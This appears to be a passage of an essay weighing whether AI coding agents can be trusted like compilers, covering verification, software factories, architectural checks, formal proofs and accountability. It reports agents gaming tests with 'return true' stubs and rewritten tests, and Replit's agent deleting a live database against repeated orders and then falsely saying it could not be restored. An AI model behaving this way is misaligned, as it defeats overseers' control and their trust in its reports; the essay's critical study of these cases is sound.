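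Compilers also have bugs. *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy* (Eline, 2026) notes that a testing tool called Csmith found many in ordinary C compilers, though none in the optimiser of CompCert, which its developers had proved correct. Most programmers use the ordinary compilers anyway. Eline argues this is because developers can trace a reported bug to the faulty code, fix it, and add a test that stops it from coming back. Nobody can yet find the numbers inside a language model that led to a wrong refund. The shop could add its own test for refunds, but that would protect only this shop, whereas a compiler fix protects everyone who uses the compiler.

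Even a model that matched compilers in all these respects would do only what compilers do. In *Coding Is Dead, Long Live Programming*, Cooper recalls that large organisations once had programmers, who specified what a program should do, and coders, who turned the specifications into code. Compilers took over much of the coders' work, but they do not choose a shop's database or decide whether the payment code may write to the ledger.

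### A compiler with a language model inside

Vando suspects that prompts with a defined meaning would need an outside tool to check the model's code, and that the result would be a slow and expensive compiler that sometimes fails. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, built something close to this. The programmer writes only conditions that the output must meet. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, there are two:

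- The result is in the list.
- No number in the list is larger than the result.

A model then writes the code and a proof that it meets the conditions, and a conventional program called Dafny checks the proof. The model must also prove that the conditions leave it no choice. If q(x, o) means that output o meets the conditions for input x, the requirement for every permitted input is:

q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂) together imply o₁ = o₂

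Without the first condition, any sufficiently large number would qualify, so the system would reject the specification. It would also reject a refund rule that allowed both $10 and $15. A further proof shows that some acceptable output always exists, which rules out contradictory conditions. People can then know what the code computes without reading it.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each produced verified versions of three programs: a Sudoku solver, a file compressor and an interpreter for a small programming language. The proofs did not cover speed, which varied widely. After each model had one round to make its programs faster, Fable's Sudoku solver took 0.13 seconds on the hardest puzzles and Astra's took 47.8 seconds. Fable's programs had taken about 21 hours to produce and cost $1,026 at list prices, compared with 33 minutes and $47 for Astra's.

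Djinnlang shows that the compiler analogy can hold when the input is exact and something other than the model checks the output. It can't yet describe programs that do several things at once with shared data, as an online shop must. It also wouldn't make the shop owner's request safe, because somebody has to write the conditions. The uniqueness proof would reveal that nobody had decided when the 30 days begin, but it wouldn't catch a rule that wrongly counted from the order date.

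### What aviation demands of a code generator

Some aircraft software comes from code generators whose output engineers don't check in all the usual ways. Aviation Today's *Thales Develops, Verifies Autocode Generator Using AdaCore Tool* (2017) reports on one that turns a structured description into source code for aircraft electronics. DO-178C is the standard for airborne software, and DO-330 covers the tools. According to FAS, an industry forum on aviation software, a tool needs "qualification" if it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. Engineers can therefore check either the tool or its output.

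Qualifying a code generator takes more evidence when a failure could do more harm. According to Rapita Systems, a generator whose code runs on an aircraft needs the strictest level of qualification for the most critical software and lower levels for less critical software. Taft reports that the strictest level often takes hundreds of hours per thousand lines of the tool's own code. At 200 hours per thousand lines, a 50,000-line generator would take 10,000 hours to qualify.

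AdaCore's *TQL 1 Qualification of a Model Based Code Generator* (2016) divides the work between the tool's maker and its user. The maker verifies that the generated code follows the tool's written requirements and means the same as the design diagrams it came from. The user has to establish that those requirements are right for the project, since the approval applies to one specific aircraft system. If the maker built the generator with other tools and didn't check their output, those tools need qualification as well, according to FAS. Ansys' *Efficient Verification of Safe Space Software with ECSS-E-ST-40C and ECSS-Q-ST-80C*, which covers the equivalent rules for spacecraft, adds that users of Ansys' generator may review and test the design diagrams instead of verifying the source code, but only if they never edit that code.

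A general-purpose language model seems unlikely to qualify, because its maker would have to specify what code each English request should produce and then show that billions of learned numbers produce it. The maker would have to do this again for each new version. Engineers can still use a model to write flight software if they verify the result in full. They could also have it write a conventional generator and then qualify that. But the engineers who leave generated code unread have reviewed the design it came from, and nobody reviews the design when a shop owner accepts an agent's architecture.

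### When rewriting is cheap

Someone could accept all this and still argue that a faulty program matters little if an agent can replace it overnight. Agents can already build a small web application for a few dollars. If the shop's direct call to the ledger causes problems, the owner could ask for a new version that uses a queue.

The programmer Chad Fowler (not the Martin Fowler of earlier sections) has worked out what this would mean for architecture, which has long meant the things that are hard to change. *Most of Your Architecture Was Just Expensive Code* (Fowler, 2026) separates two reasons for the difficulty. A company may keep a web framework for a decade only because replacing it would mean rewriting millions of lines. Other decisions are hard to change because much of the system's meaning depends on them, such as which department's software holds the authoritative customer records.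 The two looked alike when code was expensive. Agents greatly reduce the cost of rewriting, but they do much less to make the second kind of decision easier to change.

To tell them apart, he asks of each feature of a system: "If I regenerated the system tomorrow and this changed, would I care?"

Suppose an agent rebuilds the shop with a different web framework, the library that receives customers' requests and sends back pages. If the pages work as before and are just as fast, the owner has no reason to care. Choosing a framework seemed like an architectural decision only because replacing one used to take so much work.

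Now suppose the new version lets the payment code write directly to the ledger. Sales still appear in the accounts, so a demonstration would look the same. But if somebody had deliberately allowed only the accounting code to change the ledger, the shop has lost that protection, and a fault in the payment code can now corrupt the accounts. Chad Fowler would count this as a change to the architecture, even if the new code is shorter and passes every test.

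Repeated payments are a third case. A customer's connection drops after they press "pay", and their browser sends the request again. The old version recognised the second request and charged the card only once, which programmers call idempotence. If the new version charges the card twice, that matters to everyone, though they may not notice until a customer complains.

Asking whether part of a system would be missed is useful only to someone who can answer. The owner would certainly object to double charges, but may have no opinion about which code writes to which table. Chad Fowler accepts this limit. A person who no longer knows why the ledger is separate can't recover the reason by asking whether they would miss the separation. Fowler wants teams to ask while they still understand the system, and to record the answers outside the code. If a later rebuild causes an unexpected failure, the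 team has found a rule it didn't know it depended on.

He thinks architecture matters more when code is easy to produce, and he redefines it as the set of constraints on how a system is allowed to change. If an agent can write a hundred versions of a component and eighty pass the obvious tests, somebody still has to rule out those that shouldn't be run. He would enforce as many constraints as possible with automatic checks and record the reason for each, so that a later team can tell when it no longer applies. He notes that the difficulty of making changes used to offer some protection. Nobody casually changed who could write to the ledger when that took six months, but an agent can do it in seconds while fixing something else. For now, he thinks teams should keep reading generated code.

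Writing the constraints down in advance may be harder than this suggests. Unmesh Joshi argues in a conversation with Martin Fowler that a first specification is "at best a hypothesis", because people discover much of a design while writing the code (Joshi and Fowler, 2025, *Conversation*). Easy rewriting helps, since a team can build a version, learn from it and throw it away. But Joshi argues that the learning comes from working closely with the code, which people skip when they treat it as disposable.

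### What a rewrite leaves behind

A new program inherits the old one's data. If the shop's first version stored only the total for each order, the agent can change the database in minutes, but it can't recover what a customer paid for one mug last year unless somebody kept the price elsewhere. New code can also prevent further double charges, but the shop still has to find and repay the customers it overcharged.

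Other people's software may depend on the shop's too. For example, a delivery company's system might collect new orders every hour in an agreed format. If the rebuilt shop renames "postcode" to "postal_code", parcels may stop going out, and the owner can't regenerate the delivery company's software to match.

Staff also get used to a program's quirks. They may have learned to type "GIFT" after a customer's name to get an order wrapped, a habit that isn't in any specification. A tidier version that rejects capital letters after a name would stop this from working.

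Variation between runs matters for generated code, though Vando is right that it is unimportant for compilers. Recompiling a program doesn't change its defined behaviour, but an owner who has the whole shop rebuilt to fix a slow order page might get refund program B instead of C, unless a test or written rule requires C. Each rebuild therefore needs checking, which may soon cost more than the code.

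### Leaving the repairs to later models

A team might also accept a bad design now and bet that better models will make it easy to repair later. Chad Fowler mentions the view that sufficiently capable models will eventually cope with whatever tangled code people give them.

Some evidence supports this. In an April 2026 post that Willison quotes, Karpathy wrote that OpenAI's best coding model could work for an hour and coherently restructure an entire codebase. Willison also describes how Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used an agent to improve Liquid, a 20-year-old program that hundreds of people had worked on and that builds web pages. After around 120 automated experiments, Liquid did its main work 53% faster. So agents can already improve mature code that other people wrote. Lütke, however, gave the agent a speed to measure and 974 tests to keep it from breaking anything, but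 a team that wants to divide its code into components better has no comparable measure.

Chad Fowler also reports that Dex Horthy's company, HumanLayer, tried to develop software without people reviewing the code. It worked for a while, but after several serious failures the team reportedly found it easier to rebuild parts of the system by hand than to fix what the agents had written. This is a secondhand account of one company's experience, and newer models might have managed the repair. Scores on building new programs can't show whether they would have, so a better test would be to give a new model a badly structured program from an old one and measure whether later changes become easier.

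A model that repairs code also has to recognise what is broken. Trail of Bits describes a case in which its plagiarism detector crashed and a user asked Claude to fix it. Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself repeatedly, which can exhaust a program's memory, and rewrote it. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the detector no longer produced results. The original function was fine because its inputs never made it repeat more than a few times. The crash actually came from two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which the user's Mac treated as the same file. A better model might have found this by experimenting. However, if the shop's refund code counts from the day of the order, a later model cannot find out by experimenting whether the owner wanted that.

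The bet is most reasonable for faults that do no harm before they are fixed, such as an overly long function that still gives the right answers. It is a poor bet for the missing prices, because every order the shop takes before the repair adds another record that no model can complete.

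## Whether tests and proofs can replace understanding

A team that rewrites its code every few weeks needs a way to accept each new version without reading it. Some engineers think automatic checks are enough and that nobody has to understand the code.

How convincing this is depends on the check. The table lists five that an online shop could use, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
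|---|---|---|
| Tests that the agent can read and change | The program gives the listed results | Whether it works in any other case |
| Scenarios that the agent can't see | The program probably copes with similar cases | Cases nobody thought of, and how the code is organised |
| Comparison with a trusted older program | Both programs give the same results on the inputs tried | Whether the owner still wants those results |
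| Architectural rule check | The code obeys a stated rule about its structure | Whether the rule is a good one, and the rest of the structure |
| Formal proof | Every permitted input meets the specification | Whether the specification is what the owner wants |

Unlike the others, the rule check examines how the parts of the code connect, not what the program does. A team would normally use it alongside tests or proofs.

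### StrongDM's software factory

In July 2025, three people at StrongDM, a security software company, began testing how far they could get without writing any code by hand. McCarthy (2026) writes in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that their rules barred people from writing or reviewing code. Agents receive a specification, write the program, then test and correct it until it passes.

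The team made little progress until it added tests, and then the agents began to take shortcuts. One was to write "return true", which makes a function report success without doing any work. If a shop tests its payment check only with a successful payment, a function that always returns "true" passes, and the shop then sends goods to people whose cards were declined. An agent can also rewrite a test to match its code if the two are stored together.

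The team therefore wrote "scenarios", which are stories about what a user does from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set, the examples developers keep out of a model's training so they can test it on something new. A language model judges how each scenario turns out.

Much of StrongDM's software has language models inside it and behaves differently from run to run, so the team replaced pass or fail with a fraction it calls "satisfaction":

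satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs

If 200 scenarios run five times each and 970 of the 1,000 runs go well, satisfaction is 97%. The figure is the same whether the 30 bad runs are harmless delays or all come from six scenarios in which a dismissed employee can still open the payroll, so a high average does not rule out a serious failure.

The agents also built working copies of six outside services, including Slack, Google Drive and the login service Okta. Real services limit how many requests a customer can send, but the copies let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous on a live service. A shop could copy its card company's service, cut the connection halfway through a payment a thousand times, and count how many customers paid twice. Scenarios can therefore test some quality attributes that depend on architecture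 and that an ordinary demonstration would miss.

The programmer Simon Willison visited StrongDM's AI team in October 2025 and saw working demonstrations. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) compares the hidden scenarios to an outside testing team, which is expensive but very effective. He was struck that the product managed users' permissions, because security software is what he would least expect anyone to build from unreviewed AI-written code.

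Willison's description of the copies also suggests a weakness. The agents built them largely from each service's public documentation and checked them against the libraries that other programmers use to connect to the service. If a card company sometimes sends the same confirmation twice but doesn't document this, the copy probably won't send duplicates. The shop's code could then pass every scenario and still record some sales twice.

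Hiding the scenarios may also protect less than the comparison with a holdout set suggests. A holdout set loses its value if developers keep adjusting a model to improve its score on it, and StrongDM's agents keep working until the scenarios succeed. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, agents could run the tests but not read them, and most still produced a demonstration that passed without building a complete library. McCarthy doesn't say how much the coding agents learn about a scenario that fails.

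The method is expensive too. McCarthy says a factory that spends less than $1,000 per engineer per day on model use has room for improvement. Willison calculates that this comes to $20,000 a month and says the approach would interest him far less at that price.

PostHog's later article *Can software factories actually work?* still lists StrongDM as one of the few companies that have publicly described working without people reading the code. Neither PostHog nor McCarthy reports how often the software has failed in use, or whether it has become harder to change. StrongDM's experience is good evidence that a small team can build working software this way, but little evidence of what happens to that software after a year or two.

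### The factory that HumanLayer gave up

Dex Horthy's company, HumanLayer, tried the same thing in the same month. In *Harness Engineering is not Enough*, Horthy (2026) says that the team went "full lights off" in July 2025. After a few months, he says, a fault appears that the agents can't fix, the site is down, and an engineer has to search through code that nobody has read for three months. In Heavybit's *The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, he says that in November and December the team threw away its open-source product and started again, because repairing everything would have been harder. Chad Fowler gives a less drastic, secondhand account in which the team rebuilt parts of its system by hand.

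Horthy blames the way developers train the models. A typical training task is a bug that a person could fix in about fifteen minutes. The model is rewarded if the tests pass and nothing else breaks, and is not penalized if its fix makes the program harder to change. Tests run in seconds, whereas "the cost function of bad architecture is measured in months and years".

Suppose an agent lets the shop's payment code write directly to the ledger in March, and the tests pass at once. In September the owner asks for gift cards, and the agent has to change four components where one should have been enough. By then it has made hundreds of other changes, so it is hard to work out which ones to penalize in training. A software factory that accepts whatever passes its tests has the same problem, and running more tests doesn't help if none of them measures how hard the next change will be.

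Horthy doesn't think newer models have solved this. He expects GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable would produce "a ball of spaghetti" if given five features a day for six weeks. He grants that such models can restructure 100,000 lines in an afternoon when told to, but concludes that "for now we're stuck reading the code". His team now agrees on the product's behaviour, the architecture and the main functions before an agent builds anything substantial, which makes later review quicker. According to AI Engineer, he still doubted in August 2026 that automatic code checkers and AI reviewers could replace engineers who read code.

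This is one company's experience with models from 2025, and HumanLayer now sells a tool that involves people in planning agents' work. Horthy also admits that he can't prove his claim about newer models because he lacks good benchmarks. SlopCodeBench is the closest to what he needs, and its results partly support him, since better instructions led agents to write cleaner code at the start but mostly didn't slow the later decline in quality.

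PostHog, which sells product analytics tools, replies that agents design badly because they are given only a finished specification. An agent with access to customers' weekly requests for gift cards might have planned for them. That seems right, but the extra information would improve the design without providing a way to check it. PostHog's staff still skim at least 80% of agent-written changes.

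PostHog also reports Horthy's suggestion for a faster check, which is to reveal a specification in stages and see whether the agent's code passes at every stage. This could compress months of change requests into a few hours. But someone still has to choose the requests, and a design that easily accommodates gift cards and discount codes may be hard to adapt when the owner decides to sell monthly subscriptions.

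Unattended work is easier to justify when the right answers already exist. Mechanical Orchard's *The Software Dark Factory* describes how the company replaces old business systems. The company runs the old and new programs on the same real and invented inputs, and treats every difference in their results as unfinished work. People define the job and accept the final result. Carlini's agents had a similar advantage when they could compare their compiler with GCC. But the comparison covers only behaviour, so the new program could be as badly organised as the old one. It would also reproduce an old mistake, such as counting the 30 days for a refund from the wrong date, until somebody noticed and decided to change it.

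### Checking the structure directly

Automated tests can find some structural faults in code that might otherwise stay hidden for months. An architectural rule check, which engineers also call a "fitness function", is an automated test that rejects code that breaks a stated structural rule. Chad Fowler gives an example for ArchUnit, a tool that checks Java programs, in which no class in the payments package may depend on the classes that store the ledger.

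He then imagines an agent at work on a refund fault that appears only when two operations happen at nearly the same time:

1. The agent finds a shortcut. If the payment code writes straight to the ledger's storage, the fault disappears.
2. The ordinary tests pass, and the new code is simpler than the old.
3. The rule check fails, so the system doesn't accept the change.
4. The agent looks for another solution and sends the refund through the accounting interface, which the rule allows.

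For this one rule, the check replaced an attentive reviewer. It caught the agent's shortcut without anyone having to read the code, and the agent didn't need to know why the ledger is separate.

The rule is easier to evade than it looks because it covers only the classes that the payment code uses directly. If the payment code asked a helper in another package to write to the ledger, or sent the database a command as plain text, the check would still pass. The shop could close this gap by also setting the database's permissions so that the payment program can't write to the ledger's tables, but only if someone knew that the gap existed.

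Other properties are harder to turn into a rule. Fowler's examples fall into three groups:

| Can a machine check it? | Examples | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Easily | Which parts depend on which, whether an interface still works with older programs, some rules about where data may be stored | Scan the code and settings after every change |
| With effort | Whether a repeated request charges a card only once, whether components agree after a failure, security rules that span several programs | Generate many sequences of events, explore a simplified model of the system, or monitor the live one |
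| Not at present | Whether the code in a component belongs together, whether an abstraction is a good one, whether the next ten changes will be easier or harder | An experienced engineer reads the code |

Horthy says problems with the properties in the last row take months to appear. Fowler wants teams to keep reading generated code for now because of these properties, though he expects the share of architecture that depends on human judgement to shrink.

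Someone also has to know when to drop a rule. In five years, the shop may have changed its accounting so much that the separation no longer makes sense. An agent will keep working around the obsolete restriction, which may make the program more complicated. Fowler therefore wants each rule to be kept with a record of who introduced it, which incident or regulation prompted it, who may change it and what evidence would justify changing it.

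### What a proof covers

Even a huge number of tests covers only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A function that takes eight bytes of data has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and trying them all at a million a second would take more than half a million years. Djinnlang also uses formal verification, in which a mathematical proof shows that the program meets a specification for every permitted input, and a separate program checks the proof.

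Until recently, formal verification took too much work for most software. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. It has about 8,700 lines of code (Tolmach and Klaus, *The proof is in the spec*, 2026), and verifying it took 20 person-years (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026), or roughly 435 lines per person per year.

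In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. These libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's Russian report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project turned these tests into specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of the permitted size could cause a failure.

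EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 test programs finishes normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without crashing, misusing memory or failing any check its programmers wrote into it. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor, RISC-V, running Linux. They don't cover larger files or functions that the test program never calls.

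OpenNET reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. Nobody could read them all, but nobody needs to, because the proof checker verifies them. This is the best evidence that automated checking can replace human reading, since people can now rely on the proven properties without anyone understanding why they hold. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed.

The project could apply one property to 123 different libraries because no library should ever crash. The shop needs more than that, since a program that never crashes could still refund every customer nothing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers faults like this, where software breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave and ordinary automated tools rarely detect it. The researchers tried four ways of finding such faults with language models, and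 the simplest methods worked best. So models can help here too, but they have to work out what the rule is.

For one program, the project proved more than the absence of crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude showed the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows the published standard for its format. But software that handles returned mugs for a particular shop has no published standard to be checked against.

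A proof can also cover a design that nobody has built yet. An engineer could describe the shop as a payment component, a queue and a ledger, any of which may stop at any moment. A program called a model checker could then search every possible order of events for one in which a customer pays and the sale never reaches the accounts. This would answer an architectural question that a demonstration can't. The team would still have to show that the finished code behaves like the description. Tolmach and Klaus say people tend to skip this step when an AI model writes the formal version.

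A proved program can still fail in ways the proof doesn't cover. Ten agents built and proved a version of zlib (kirancodes.me). Later testing found two bugs, both outside the proofs, according to a passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026). One let an attacker disable the program, because nobody had written a specification that ruled this out. The other was in supporting software that the proof assumed was correct.

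Fuzzing therefore remains useful, because it tests a proof's assumptions. *Keel* (2026) reports a fuzzing test that fed about 64 million altered inputs to a proved program, which checks proofs inside an operating system, and to an unproved rival. The proved program never crashed, hung or leaked memory, while fuzzing found several bugs in the rival.

### Who writes the specification

Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, and they are enthusiastic about what AI can do for the field. They cite Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who had Claude Opus 5.5 describe a piece of Anthropic's software in formal terms and got 16 sets of fixes for real bugs from a couple of short prompts. But finding bugs doesn't show that none remain. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from certain definitions, but not that those definitions match the real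 program or that the conclusion is the one people wanted.

When a model also writes the definitions, a test or proof can go wrong unnoticed. Tolmach and Klaus describe researchers who asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. The description passed every check, but it essentially restated the general method from a research paper and had little to do with Etcd's code. Such descriptions from the leading models scored nearly 100% for correct notation and about 46% for agreement with the real program.

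The researchers' other example needs only school algebra. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² is 9 × 5, or 45. They gave a model the false statement that 3ˣ⁺² is 51 and asked for a formal version. The model's version specified that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. A reader who looked only at the checker's result would have concluded that the answer was 51.

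Errors in a shop's specifications can be harder to notice. Suppose an agent proves that the ledger holds exactly one entry for every sale, however often a message arrives. To state this formally, the agent has to define when two messages are about the same sale. It might compare the order numbers assigned at checkout, or it might check whether the customer, amount and date all match. Under the second definition, if a customer buys a $15 mug in the morning and another that afternoon, the two purchases count as one sale. The accounts would be $15 short even though the proof was valid.

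Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a team that used Claude to formalise a research paper and found the definitions and theorem statements harder to write than the proofs. People had to compare every line of these definitions and statements with the paper, and the team spent most of its time making Claude's definitions readable. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026), writing for a company that publishes verified libraries, says developers should state exactly what they have verified, against which specification and on which assumptions. A shop owner would need help to judge such a statement.

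In some projects, people don't have to write a specification for each new piece of code. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a system for translating programs from one proof language to another. People define once what counts as a correct translation, and the system derives the specification for each program from the original, so the amount of human checking doesn't grow with the amount of code. Like Mechanical Orchard's comparisons, this works because an existing program already determines what the new one must do. It wouldn't work for a new shop, which has no original program to derive a specification from.

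The sceptic's first premise is that sound design requires understanding the requirements, the algorithms and the architecture. Proofs seriously weaken the claim about algorithms. If a specification covers both the result and the permitted time, and a checker accepts the proof, nobody has to understand the method, just as nobody had understood the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture when Lean accepted it. The claim about architecture is stronger, because rule checks and model checkers can establish that a design has a stated property, but not yet that the design will be easy to change.

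Tests and proofs replace almost none of the need to understand requirements, because every check starts from somebody's idea of what the software should do. The people who run unattended software factories say much the same. StrongDM's *Factory* reserves human effort for specifying what the software is for and for correcting the system as a whole. Mechanical Orchard says that before a company lets its factory run unattended, it has to ask "whether you understand what you're building well enough".

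The person who understands the requirements doesn't have to be an engineer. Like the clinic manager, the shop owner can answer a plain question, such as "If someone buys the same mug twice in one day, is that one sale or two?" An agent could work out the consequences of its specification and ask the owner about them one case at a time. This works only for the cases that come up. If neither of them asks what should happen when a card company reverses a payment six weeks later, the specification will leave it out, and the proof will still pass.

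## When to trust a tool with a design decision

Tests and proofs can't cover everything, so a shop owner who accepts an agent's design relies on it for some things that nobody has checked. How far the owner should rely on the design depends on the decision and on what people mean by trust.

### What trust means

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a faulty navigation system too much, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators trusted automatic controllers too little and lost the benefit of them.

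How far people can rely on AI tools for design depends on how reliable the tools are. People don't have to understand a tool completely before relying on it. Lee and See say that trust guides people when automation is too complex for them to understand fully.

Trust also has to be specific to the kind of decision. Suppose an agent chooses a good web framework 98% of the time but correctly sets the rules for who may see which data only 80% of the time. An owner who trusts it 90% on everything is too cautious about frameworks and not cautious enough about data access. Owners can easily make this mistake because they can see the well-made pages but not the access rules.

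Lee and See describe three kinds of information that support trust in automation: how well it has performed, how it works, and what its designers intended it for. A shop owner mostly has the first kind. People trust engineers they have never met partly because of the profession's training and regulation, and a coding agent has nothing comparable.

Confidence is how sure somebody feels, and it can grow without any change in the tool. Delegation means handing over the work. It takes little trust if the work is checked, as when an owner delegates the ledger to an agent and has an accountant check every entry. Accountability means having to answer for the result. In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025) studied how Microsoft's product managers decide which tasks to give to AI. The paper's subtitle quotes the principle that "accountability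 must not be delegated to non-human actors".

### Whether a machine can answer for a decision

That principle resembles a slide, supposedly from a 1979 IBM training session, which reads "A computer can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, quotes Jonty Wareing, who learned that someone had found the page among their father's work papers and that a flood later destroyed it. IBM's archivists couldn't find a copy.

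Masley replies in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* that people already hold computers to higher standards than they hold employees. A company can monitor its software more closely than its staff, and can replace every copy of a model that gives bad advice. He thinks the slogan really means that nobody can socially punish a computer, and he sees punishment as only a means to an end.

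Masley has a good point if the purpose of accountability is to improve future decisions. But accountability also lets people recover their losses. When a faulty ledger overcharges customers, somebody has to repay them, and a model has no money. People who know they may have to pay also have a reason to be careful.

Even if a computer can't be accountable, the people who use it can be, so the slide's conclusion doesn't follow. A bank's software can block a suspicious card payment without human approval, and the bank answers for the software's mistakes. California law now applies a similar idea. Since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't escape liability by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, defendants can still dispute what caused the harm and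 what they could have foreseen. Because the rule covers people who only used the AI, it could apply to a shop owner whose AI agent chose a database design the owner had never heard of.

Accountability is a reason for a person to have the final say, since that person takes on the risk, but it doesn't by itself make a design better or worse. A sound way of keeping customers' data separate would be just as sound if nobody were responsible for it. Accountability improves the decision only if the person can tell a good design from a bad one, or knows whom to ask.

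Customers also have difficulty judging software that no person has reviewed. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* considers what StrongDM, whose rules forbid people to review code, could truthfully tell a buyer: agents wrote the software, other agents tested it, and its satisfaction score passed a threshold. No industry standard sets a high enough score, so a buyer can't do much with this information. The usual contracts don't help either, because they disclaim liability in much the same words as when engineers reviewed every line.

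### Two design choices that went unexamined

The sceptic's third premise is that a user without expertise cannot supply the understanding a design needs or notice when it is missing. Interviews weaken the first claim, because a clinic manager who is asked the right question can supply a crucial fact. Two well-documented failures are relevant to the second claim.

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that attracted a lot of attention in January 2026. Its founder said publicly that he hadn't written a single line of code and that AI had turned his vision for the architecture into reality. *Hacking Moltbook* is a first-hand account by Wiz, the security company that found Moltbook's database open to anyone.

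Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a service that lets web pages query a database directly. In a more traditional design, only a program on the company's server can reach the database. With Supabase, every visitor's browser receives a key to it. This is safe if the database has row-level security, a set of rules about which rows each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so any visitor could use the key to read or change any row.

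Wiz's researchers browsed the site like ordinary visitors and found the key in its code within minutes. They used it to retrieve a few agents' names and secret login keys from the database. They could have taken over any of 1.5 million agent accounts. They could also see 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, and edit other people's posts. Moltbook's first fix protected only some of the tables, and visitors could still change posts. Closing every gap took just over three hours and several more rounds of reports.

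An engineer who knew Supabase would almost certainly have caught this. Another security researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found it independently, and Wiz traced the problem to a single configuration setting. The founder's site worked, and normal use would never have revealed the fault. Wiz doesn't report whether the AI tool had mentioned the missing rules. Having engineers doesn't guarantee that data is secure, though, as Wiz had earlier found a data leak at the AI company DeepSeek.

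The second failure happened in July 2025, when SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. By SaaStr's account, it had told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored.

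Replit made the design choice behind this, giving each app a single database that the agent used for development and customers used once the app was live. SaaStr admits it had never thought the development and live databases would be the same. An experienced engineer would probably have asked which database the agent was writing to, and then separated the two or removed the agent's permission to delete live data. Removing that permission would have prevented the agent from deleting the data, whereas the agent could ignore the instruction SaaStr had repeated eleven times.

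The Stack, a technology news site, calls the affair a storm in a teacup because backups existed and the user had simply believed the agent. That is a fair description of the damage, since SaaStr got its data back, but the user's trust in the agent was poorly calibrated. SaaStr could have tested the agent's claim by trying to restore the data, and an expert would have known to try.

Both faults can be fixed without users becoming experts. Within days, Replit's chief executive announced that new apps would get separate databases automatically. Replit now says that its agent works on the development database and, for most apps, reads live data only through a copy it can't change. Wiz similarly suggests that coding assistants turn on row-level security by default. The third premise is therefore too strong for choices that would be mistakes in any project, because the tool's maker can notice them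 for the user. It is more plausible for decisions that depend on the organisation. For example, no default setting can establish whether a clinic's receptionists may see why patients are coming.

### What relying on the tools does to expertise

Choosing a safe default still requires knowing what is safe, which people usually learn by doing the work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether AI assistance interferes with this learning and found that it did. Tamkin works at Anthropic and Shen did the research in a programme the company runs, so the finding goes against their sponsor's commercial interest.

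The study included 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had 35 minutes for two small programming tasks. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap is fairly large, about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738), and chance alone would produce one at least that large only about once in a hundred such trials (p = 0.010). The groups differed most on questions about finding faults. The group without AI had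 run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them.

AI didn't make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to it. How they used it seemed to matter a great deal:

| What participants did with the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the second task | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
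| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. But these groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may already have been more eager to learn.

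The trial lasted about an hour, concerned one library and used a chatbot. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, which require less thought from the user. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) separates skills people are still forming from skills they already have, and counts a professional learning an unfamiliar library as still forming that skill. So the trial is evidence that AI can slow the training of future experts, but not that it makes experienced architects forget how to design.

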